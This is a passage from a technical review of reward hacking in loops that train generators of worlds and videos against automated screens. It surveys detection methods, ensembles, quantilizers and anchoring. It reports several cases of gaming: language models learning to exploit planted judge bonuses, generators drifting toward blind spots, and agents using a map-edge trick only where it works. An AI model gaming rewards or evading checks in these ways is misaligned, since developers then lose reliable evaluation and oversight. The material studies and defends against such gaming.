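The gap grows from 6 points to 30 when the held-out screen catches most edge levels, but shrinks from 5 points to 3 when the held-out screen shares the blind spot. A developer could easily mistake the smaller gap for an improvement.

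A held-out screen needs its own test against human labels. In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had four annotators judge about 2,000 generated robot videos on six physical questions and one about following instructions, and kept more than 12,000 ratings. They trained a 9-billion-parameter judge on most of them and tested it on 1,400 ratings of 200 other videos. It agreed with people 73.7% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the best general-purpose model. A judge that never found a fault would have scored 56.4%, so the trained judge's individual verdicts are not very reliable.

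It was better at comparing videos. Given two videos made for the same task, it agreed with people's choice in 39 of 50 pairs from generators in its training data and 38 of 50 from other generators. Older reward models agreed with people on only 17 to 28 of the 50 pairs from those other generators. The new model's similar performance on both sets is encouraging, because a held-out screen has to judge a generator that keeps changing. But Chu and colleagues did not follow a generator through rounds of retraining against another screen, which would move its output towards that screen's mistakes.

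Yang and colleagues' system measures geometry directly for several kinds of fault, for example by tracking whether an object starts moving before the robot touches it. Its AUROC, the chance that a faulty video gets a worse score than a sound one, averaged 0.894 over the five faults, against 0.828 for Gemini 4 Argon, the best general model they tried. Other judges trained specifically for video reached at most 0.729 on any fault. The system also flagged 8% to 18% of real recordings, depending on the fault, so some flags are normal, and here too a change in the rate is more informative than its level.

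### Planting known defects

Developers can also add worlds they know are defective to the stream before screening and count how many pass. They should make new ones for each round, either by breaking good levels from the current batch or by copying defects from the latest audit. Otherwise they will repeat the mistake of the frozen benchmark. They should also report each kind of defect separately. If 19 or 20 of 20 planted edge levels pass, the screen has a blind spot there, whatever its average catch rate. This method tests only for flaws that somebody has thought of.

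Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaw in the judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model and gave its answers a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. By comparing scores with and without the bonus, they estimated that this began between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation started earlier when the feature was already about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and after step 450 when the odds of finding it in a good answer were only about half those for a bad one. If the same holds for training worlds, developers should first plant the flaws that tend to occur in otherwise good worlds.

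Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training log and looks for exploitation. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and visible scores, but not the separate clean score. The best version found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of when it started was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read each step separately, missed three of the six. The agent's advantage seems to come from comparing early answers with late ones, and a reviewer could compare levels from the first and tenth batches in the same way. All six runs contained exploitation, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

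Designers can find some weaknesses before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) took known ways of gaming language-model judges and tested which ones a model would exploit when trained against a given judge.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, propose a test that rewrites an answer in a different format with the same content, then changes the content and keeps the format. If the score depends mostly on the format, they flag the answer. For agents, they slightly alter features such as a simulator's physics. If the reward then disappears, it probably came from a bug. Zhou and colleagues similarly replaced a game's placeholder art, and the judge's score rose.

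The full system also tracks how closely the judge's scores follow human judgements. For answers judged by GPT-4, it found 78.6% of the gaming that people had identified, and 74.2% of its flags were correct. In one set of training runs, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human judgements fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints. The system's warnings came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed that quality had dropped.

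The stress test alone found only 11% to 18% of exploits that don't depend on format, such as confidently stated falsehoods, while tracking the correlation with human judgements found 67% to 71%. The map-edge trick is probably one of these exploits, since redecorating the level would not affect it. Developers who track agreement with human judgements should calculate it only among worlds that pass the classifier, because agreement on obvious failures can make up most of the total, as it could have in the physics-animation study.

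### Watching the output change

Designers can use KL divergence to measure how far the generator has moved from the original, without any labels. If the generator writes text or code, they can sample worlds from the current one and average the difference between the log-probabilities that the current and original generators assign to them. But this distance doesn't show whether the generator has got better or worse. In the running example, it keeps growing while the defective share falls and then rises again. A large distance is a reason to label new worlds, because the old labels are for worlds from a different generator.

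Measuring variety is more useful if developers also check which kinds of level are becoming more common. They can sort the survivors into clusters of similar levels, compare the clusters from batch to batch, and inspect a few levels from each fast-growing cluster. With batches of 10,000, the edge levels among the survivors increase from 98 in the first batch to about 240 in the fifth, while defects in a random sample of 300 would rise only from about 6 to 9. The method works only if the sorting program groups edge levels together, which it may not do if it compares only how levels look.

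Wu and colleagues treat falling variance in the reward as a sign of gaming. If a generator settles on a narrow range of high-scoring images, their scores become similar. With reward models of 1 and 2 billion parameters, the variance fell early in training. With the largest, at 26 billion, it stayed high, and human evaluators gave the generator tuned on that model a score of 84.8, compared with 74.9 for the one tuned on the smallest. The larger reward model was also more accurate, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the variance itself predicted quality.

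In the running example, a developer who treated falling variance as a warning would be misled. The variance in a level's chance of passing falls from 0.047 to 0.0007 in two rounds, while the worlds are improving because the crashing levels disappear. It then rises to 0.008 by the twentieth round, while the worlds are getting worse because the edge levels spread.

### Testing the trained agent

Developers can periodically train a new agent on the worlds that pass the classifier and test it in a simulator that people built and checked. This test comes closest to measuring what developers care about, but it is slow and expensive. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 attempts per agent, even before allowing for differences between training runs. The map-edge trick also doesn't work in a trusted simulator, so an agent that uses it only where it works would pass. To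 catch such an agent, developers can add a few worlds with a planted exploit and count how often the agent uses it.

Researchers can test a video generator without training an agent by extracting the robot's movements from a generated video and replaying them in a simulator. Yang and colleagues point out that this works only for scenes that the simulator supports. The replay may also fail because of the tool that extracts the movements, even when the video is sound.

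### When the held-out screen shares the blind spot

Language-model judges share many mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of their ten judges. A standard formula for *n* judges with average error correlation ρ gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

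*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

These ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Errors were even more closely correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones, and the panel was little or no better than its best member.

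Using a different type of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a judge of another design. On 83 of the questions that this judge confidently got wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer 82 times. Some of these apparent mistakes could be errors in the human labels, since so many judges disagreed with the labels. Wong and colleagues also found that judges not used in training became less accurate on the trained model's answers.

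When the held-out screen has the same blind spot, the gap between the two screens is no longer useful. Human labels on randomly chosen levels still work if the inspectors test things that neither screen tests. Repeated readings and growing clusters still lead people to suspicious levels, because neither depends on a second screen. Planted edge levels would expose the blind spot in both screens, but only after someone has discovered the trick. Testing the agent in planted worlds has the same limitation.

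A held-out screen is also more likely to catch what the original misses if it examines different evidence. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Gemini looked for objects passing through solid surfaces. It reached an AUROC of 0.781 when given 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, and 0.894 when a geometry program chose the frames where a collision seemed likely. In the running example, a simple program that walks to every edge of the map would probably make a better held-out screen than a stronger language model that reads the same level description as the original screen.

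## What limits the drift, and what does each remedy cost?

Developers who find a generator drifting can select its worlds less strictly, repair the screen, or give the generator less feedback from the screen. Each has drawbacks. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from chatbots, video models and robots, and only a little from generators of training worlds.

### Selecting less

In principle, stopping early has no downside in the running example, because retraining after the second round only makes the worlds worse. But developers need labelled worlds to detect when the decline begins.

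*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. Its HedgeTune procedure uses this result to find the best number of candidates from a set of outputs that have both proxy and true scores. The paper states the theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, which seems too general. If the running example also contained one very rare kind of sound level that always passed, the sound share would rise, fall as the edge levels spread, and rise again hundreds of rounds later. HedgeTune should still work for a short loop if the developers pay for true labels at several strengths of selection.

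Capping retries limits selection within each request. In the earlier example of 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard requests, unlimited retries gave 2,000 worlds, 38% of them defective. A cap of three attempts per request gives 1,162 worlds, 12% of them defective, but only 45 are sound worlds for hard requests, compared with 246 without the cap. The best cap depends on the screen's errors. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a chatbot experiment in which a quarter of the reward model's labels were wrong, and picking from more than 16 candidates made the answers worse.

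Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a simulated robot in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. A model proposed up to 75 short movements at each step, and the researchers used a second copy of the simulator to pick the best one. With an accurate copy, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised the share of attempts completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8%. When the researchers built errors into the copy, such as an arm that responds too strongly to commands, the share rose only to 47.0%. In one group of tasks it fell from 82% to 70% between 30 and 75 candidates, though they chose that group because it showed the effect strongly.

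They also counted unsafe movements that the faulty copy had predicted would be safe. Choosing from 5 candidates led to 95 such movements, and choosing from 75 at the same moments led to 161. A stricter threshold on the copy's predictions can't remove them, so developers have to repair the copy or use fewer candidates.

### Choosing at random from the top

Another option is to keep all the candidates but weaken the selection among them. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best one. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), the expected harm from a random pick from the top tenth is at most ten times that from a random pick from all the options.

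Suppose the generator makes a harmful world once in 10,000 attempts, and the screen always gives it the highest score. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 worlds would select a harmful one almost one time in ten, while picking at random from the top tenth would do so one time in 1,000. But the random pick lowers the average score of the selected worlds. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 averages about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and a random pick from the top tenth about 1.8.

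A yes/no screen already acts as a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of options, because a random survivor is a random pick from the worlds that passed. It also has the same guarantee: if a fraction *Z* of worlds passes, no world can become more than 1/*Z* times as common. Retraining the generator on the survivors weakens this guarantee because the limits multiply. After three rounds of retraining on random picks from the top tenth, a flaw could be up to 1,000 times as common as at the start. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the starting distribution.

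Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) extended the theory and tested it. If ordinary draws have an average hidden cost *k*, and the score never undervalues anything, then picks from the top fraction *q* have an average hidden cost of at most *k*/*q*. If the score can undervalue good options by up to *c*, the limit becomes (*k* + (1 − *q*)*c*) ÷ *q*. Screens undervalue some sound worlds, so the looser limit applies to screening.

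Carey compared quantilizers with agents trained to maximize a flawed score and with agents that copied human demonstrations, using three game and control tasks. The maximizing agents exploited the flawed score in all three. In a pinball game, for example, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every task, but they beat copying in only one, and only when they learned from the top 1% of demonstrations. For a world generator, copying corresponds to leaving the generator unchanged, so mild selection could prevent the damage but bring little benefit.

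A softer version makes the chance of picking a candidate rise smoothly with its score. Khattar and colleagues tried this with 75 candidates. For two kinds of simulator error, it raised safe completions to 53.0% and 52.2%, about four percentage points more than always picking the top scorer. When the error was noise in the objects' positions, the gain was about one point. No single setting was best for every error, so a developer would need some true outcomes to choose one.

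### Staying near a reference

Limiting how far the generator moves from its starting point protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, but it also limits the improvement.

*CoRe* tuned a video generator against a fixed reward model. Without an anchor, the videos blurred within about 15 updates and collapsed by update 100. An anchor to real video prevented that, but the reward then showed no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates. In one anchored run, the generator still gamed the reward, which rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 updates while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28. *CoRe* concludes that a fixed reward leads either to rapid gaming or to very little progress.

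Mixing reference worlds into each round's training data works in a similar way, though in the running example reference worlds had to make up about a fifth of the data to keep edge levels below a tenth of the output. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes DDRL, a method that pulls a generator towards real data throughout reinforcement learning. Its developers used more than a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations, so anchoring is at least practical on an industrial scale.

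Reference data can bring its own faults. *SHIFT* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a video generator fine-tuned on real clips alone produced sharper clips that barely moved, and a motion score fell from 4.39 to 2.69. Reference worlds from the original generator contain its flaws, including the edge levels. Levels that people build and check avoid those flaws but are expensive. If a batch of 10,000 needed 2,000 of them, they would cost between $400,000 and $4 million at the prices Barber and Denain heard, although developers could reuse them every round.

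### Repairing the screen

Edge levels spread because they pass more often than sound ones, so a repaired screen doesn't have to catch them all to stop the spread. The table shows the effects of several changes over 20 rounds of perfect retraining, assuming that separate readings or screens err independently within each kind of level.

| Change to the screen | Sound levels accepted | Edge levels accepted | Edge share after 20 rounds |
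| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 98% | 39% |
| Extra check that catches a fifth of edge levels | 80% | 78% | 0.7% |
| Second reading for every rejected level | 96% | almost 100% | 2.4% |
| Five similar screens that must all accept | 33% | 90% | almost 100% |
| Four of those, plus one that catches most edge levels | 31% | 28% | 0.1% |

An extra check that catches only a fifth of edge levels is enough to make them rarer, as long as the catches are scattered across all edge levels. If the check always caught the same recognisable fifth, the rest would still pass 98% of the time and spread as before.

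Programs that run the generated world make good extra checks, because persuasive text or attractive pictures can't influence them. Shen and colleagues replayed a known best strategy through each world, and Zhou and colleagues launched each game. But somebody has to devise and write each test, and the generator can still drift towards worlds that pass it for the wrong reasons, as may have happened with Zhou and colleagues' games.

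Judges that combine several ratings need a different remedy, because a good rating on one quality can hide a failure on another. Li and colleagues' failure gate sets the whole score to zero when the evidence establishes that the task failed. But a mistaken finding of failure then removes a sound world entirely, so such gates suit failures that are easy to recognise.

Giving rejected levels a second reading slows the drift because some sound levels pass the second time. The edge levels would then need about 112 rounds, instead of 23, to overtake the sound ones. But plainly defective levels would pass nearly twice as often. Rereading also helps only when rejections are partly random, so it wouldn't recover unusual levels that the judge always rejects.

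### Ensembles and the errors they share

One possible remedy is to use several screens at once, and early results were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. They optimized a small language model against each combination and measured the results with a much larger gold model.

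With a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, best-of-N selection still overoptimized when it used the ensemble's plain average score. Quality did not decline, even with 12,500 candidates, when selection used the ensemble's lowest score or penalized disagreement among its models. Ensembles improved final quality by up to about 75% compared with a single model. In reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

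Coste and colleagues explain that taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the output. It therefore fails when all five models share a blind spot, and so does the disagreement penalty, because the models agree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites a later finding that ensembles "reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking". Panels of language-model judges have the same weakness, since their errors are correlated.

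Requiring unanimous approval from yes/no screens can do harm. In the table, five similar screens together reject two-thirds of the sound levels but only a tenth of the edge levels, so one round of retraining shifts the mix as much as five rounds with a single screen. The last row also has five screens, but one of them examines something the others ignore. Developers who can run five screens should therefore choose ones that examine different kinds of evidence, and should be wary of requiring unanimity unless at least one screen is known to catch the flaw.

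### Retraining the screen alongside the generator

A screen trained on the first batch has had no training on the worlds that appear later. Developers can keep retraining it on the generator's newest output, as in *CoRe*, where the screen is a small layer that scores videos from the video generator's internal features. Before each update to the generator, the researchers train this layer for ten steps on newly generated videos and on real videos of good and poor quality. It learns to score the good real videos above the other two kinds. Without the poor real videos, it could do this by detecting quirks of generated video that are unrelated to quality.

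The generator gains nothing further once its video scores as well as a good real video made for the same prompt, which happened in 44% of its updates. Two extra terms pull it towards real videos.

Retraining the scoring layer alone wasn't enough. In runs without these safeguards, the movement score first rose from 68 to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20 as the generator settled on nearly motionless clips, which scored well for consistency from frame to frame. With the safeguards, the movement score was still 87 after 600 updates, and the average of six quality measures was 84.1, compared with 81.4 for the untuned generator. But consistency of the main subject fell from 96.4 to 92.9, and image quality from 67.9 to 64.4.

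Training took only about eight hours of GPU time, but the generator was small, at 1.3 billion parameters, and all of these scores came from automatic measures. The run also ended at update 600. One of the unprotected runs still looked healthy at update 400 but had collapsed by update 750, so this run could have gone wrong if it had continued.

This arrangement resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a classifier learns to tell real examples from generated ones while a generator learns to fool it. GANs are often unstable because each network keeps changing the other's target. Ye and colleagues attribute the instability to training signals that flow directly from the classifier into the generator. They also retrain their classifiers on the newest videos, but they use the classifiers' scores only to set how strongly the generator learns from each video. *CoRe* does send signals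 directly into the generator, and it depends more on its anchors.

When Ye and colleagues added this retraining to their full system, the appearance score rose from 82.5 to 83.6, the measured distance from real video fell from 460 to 402, and the motion score fell from 89.3 to 87.0. The untuned generator had scored 83.7, 396 and 85.9 on the same measures. So retraining the classifiers mostly undid damage from the tuning, but it also reduced the extra motion that the tuning had added. The whole method took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

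Neither team generated training worlds, which add two difficulties. The screen needs reference worlds known to be sound, and if it learns to score worlds higher for resembling them, it will reject sound but unusual worlds. It also needs the relevant evidence. If its only input is a description of each level that leaves out the map edge, more retraining won't help it detect the trick.

### Passing less information to the generator

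A developer can keep the 1/*Z* limit in place indefinitely by filtering the worlds without ever retraining the generator. But the generator then never improves, and every rejected world is wasted. At a pass rate of 1% and AutoEnv's price of about four dollars a world, each accepted world would cost about $400.

Developers who do retrain can rotate between screens. The held-out screen described earlier accepts 75% of sound levels and 30% of edge levels. Alternating it with the original screen would halve the odds of an edge level every two rounds, and using it in one round out of five would be just enough to keep edge levels from spreading. Rotation also rejects fewer sound levels than applying both screens every round. But once the held-out screen helps select training worlds, it can no longer serve as an independent audit. If both screens have the same blind spot, rotation doesn't slow the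 drift.

An audit can leak information even when its verdicts never enter the training data. Suppose developers revise a screen 50 times, test each version on the same 300 labelled worlds and keep the best one. Some of its advantage will be luck on those 300 worlds. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse such a set, called a holdout, without being misled by luck. The developers never see the holdout directly. They work on a separate training set and use a program to check each result against the holdout. If the two results are close enough, the program confirms this and reveals nothing more. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget.

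The same paper explains why short answers are safer. If everything the developers have learned from the holdout fits in *k* bits, the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2^*k*, because there are at most that many possible histories. For example, if an audit reports only "continue" or "stop" after each of 20 rounds, and the loop ends at the first "stop", there are 21 possible histories and the chance grows at most 21-fold. An audit that reports the exact number of defects each round allows far more histories, so the bound is much looser.

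This protection needs many labels. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the required data grows with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions need about twice as many labelled worlds. *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level* (2019) criticizes the 2015 method for requiring developers to fix the number of questions and the budget in advance. Its alternative avoids this and needs a smaller holdout, but the example still uses 4,000 samples. At ten minutes each, labelling 4,000 worlds would take about 670 hours.

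The guarantee also assumes that the examples come from one fixed distribution. A drifting generator breaks that assumption, so developers still can't learn from old labelled worlds what its new ones are like. The method is useful mainly for developers who keep revising a screen against the same labelled set, as Li and colleagues did through 16 versions of their video judge.

### Should developers fix the judge, limit the search or remove the score?

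Some researchers treat gaming mainly as a fault of the judge, so they think the generator should search more widely as the judge improves. The work on retrained screens leans this way, and two experiments support it. Khattar and colleagues found that more candidates helped overall, and helped most when the simulator was accurate. In Zhou and colleagues' programming experiment, extra candidates helped mainly when the screen was strict. But real judges aren't guaranteed to be accurate. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, strict selection requires a score that tracks true quality almost perfectly, and no judge of whole worlds is likely to be that good.

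Taylor's quantilizers reflect the opposite view, that developers should limit optimization regardless of the judge. The strongest argument for this view is that the limit applies even to flaws nobody has discovered. The argument against it is that the limit also restricts improvement. Carey's quantilizers rarely beat plain copying, and the anchored generator in *CoRe* made little progress.

Another approach is to use only checks that give the generator no score to maximize, as in Zhou and colleagues' launch test. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) provide mixed evidence for this in *SoliReward*. They had people label videos pass or fail, then trained a scoring model to rank passing videos above failing ones. In a second version, they also trained it to give all passing videos similar scores, so that tuning would push the generator less toward the few highest-scoring ones. The generator's motion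 quality rose from −0.10 before tuning to 0.17 with the first version and 0.33 with the second.

They then pushed the scores further towards a plain pass or fail, and motion quality dropped to 0.12. All of these scoring models were about 78% accurate, so accuracy didn't explain the difference. The generator probably benefited from knowing how close a failed video had come to passing. Another automatic model measured motion quality, and we don't know whether people would have agreed with its scores. Still, the experiment suggests flattening the scores of worlds that pass while leaving some detail in the scores of those that fail.

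Having a language model answer yes or no doesn't really remove the score, because the generator can still raise the probability of a yes. Edge levels spread this way in the running example. The approach needs a check that returns the same result every time, which usually means a program.

When a program can test for a defect, such as a missing submit button or an unreachable goal, developers should first write the test and then let the generator search fairly freely. Many defects are harder to test, such as a story that misdescribes the rules, physics that looks plausible but is wrong, or content that nobody wanted. Adding more language-model judges does little for these, because the judges share so many errors. Limits on selection, trusted reference worlds and a screen that people keep updating with new labels suit them better, because none of these requires a program that recognises the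 defect. Even these may not be enough for unwanted content, because *No Safe Dose* showed that image generators can produce it even when their training data has been filtered. Developers would therefore need to screen the output of even a well-anchored generator.
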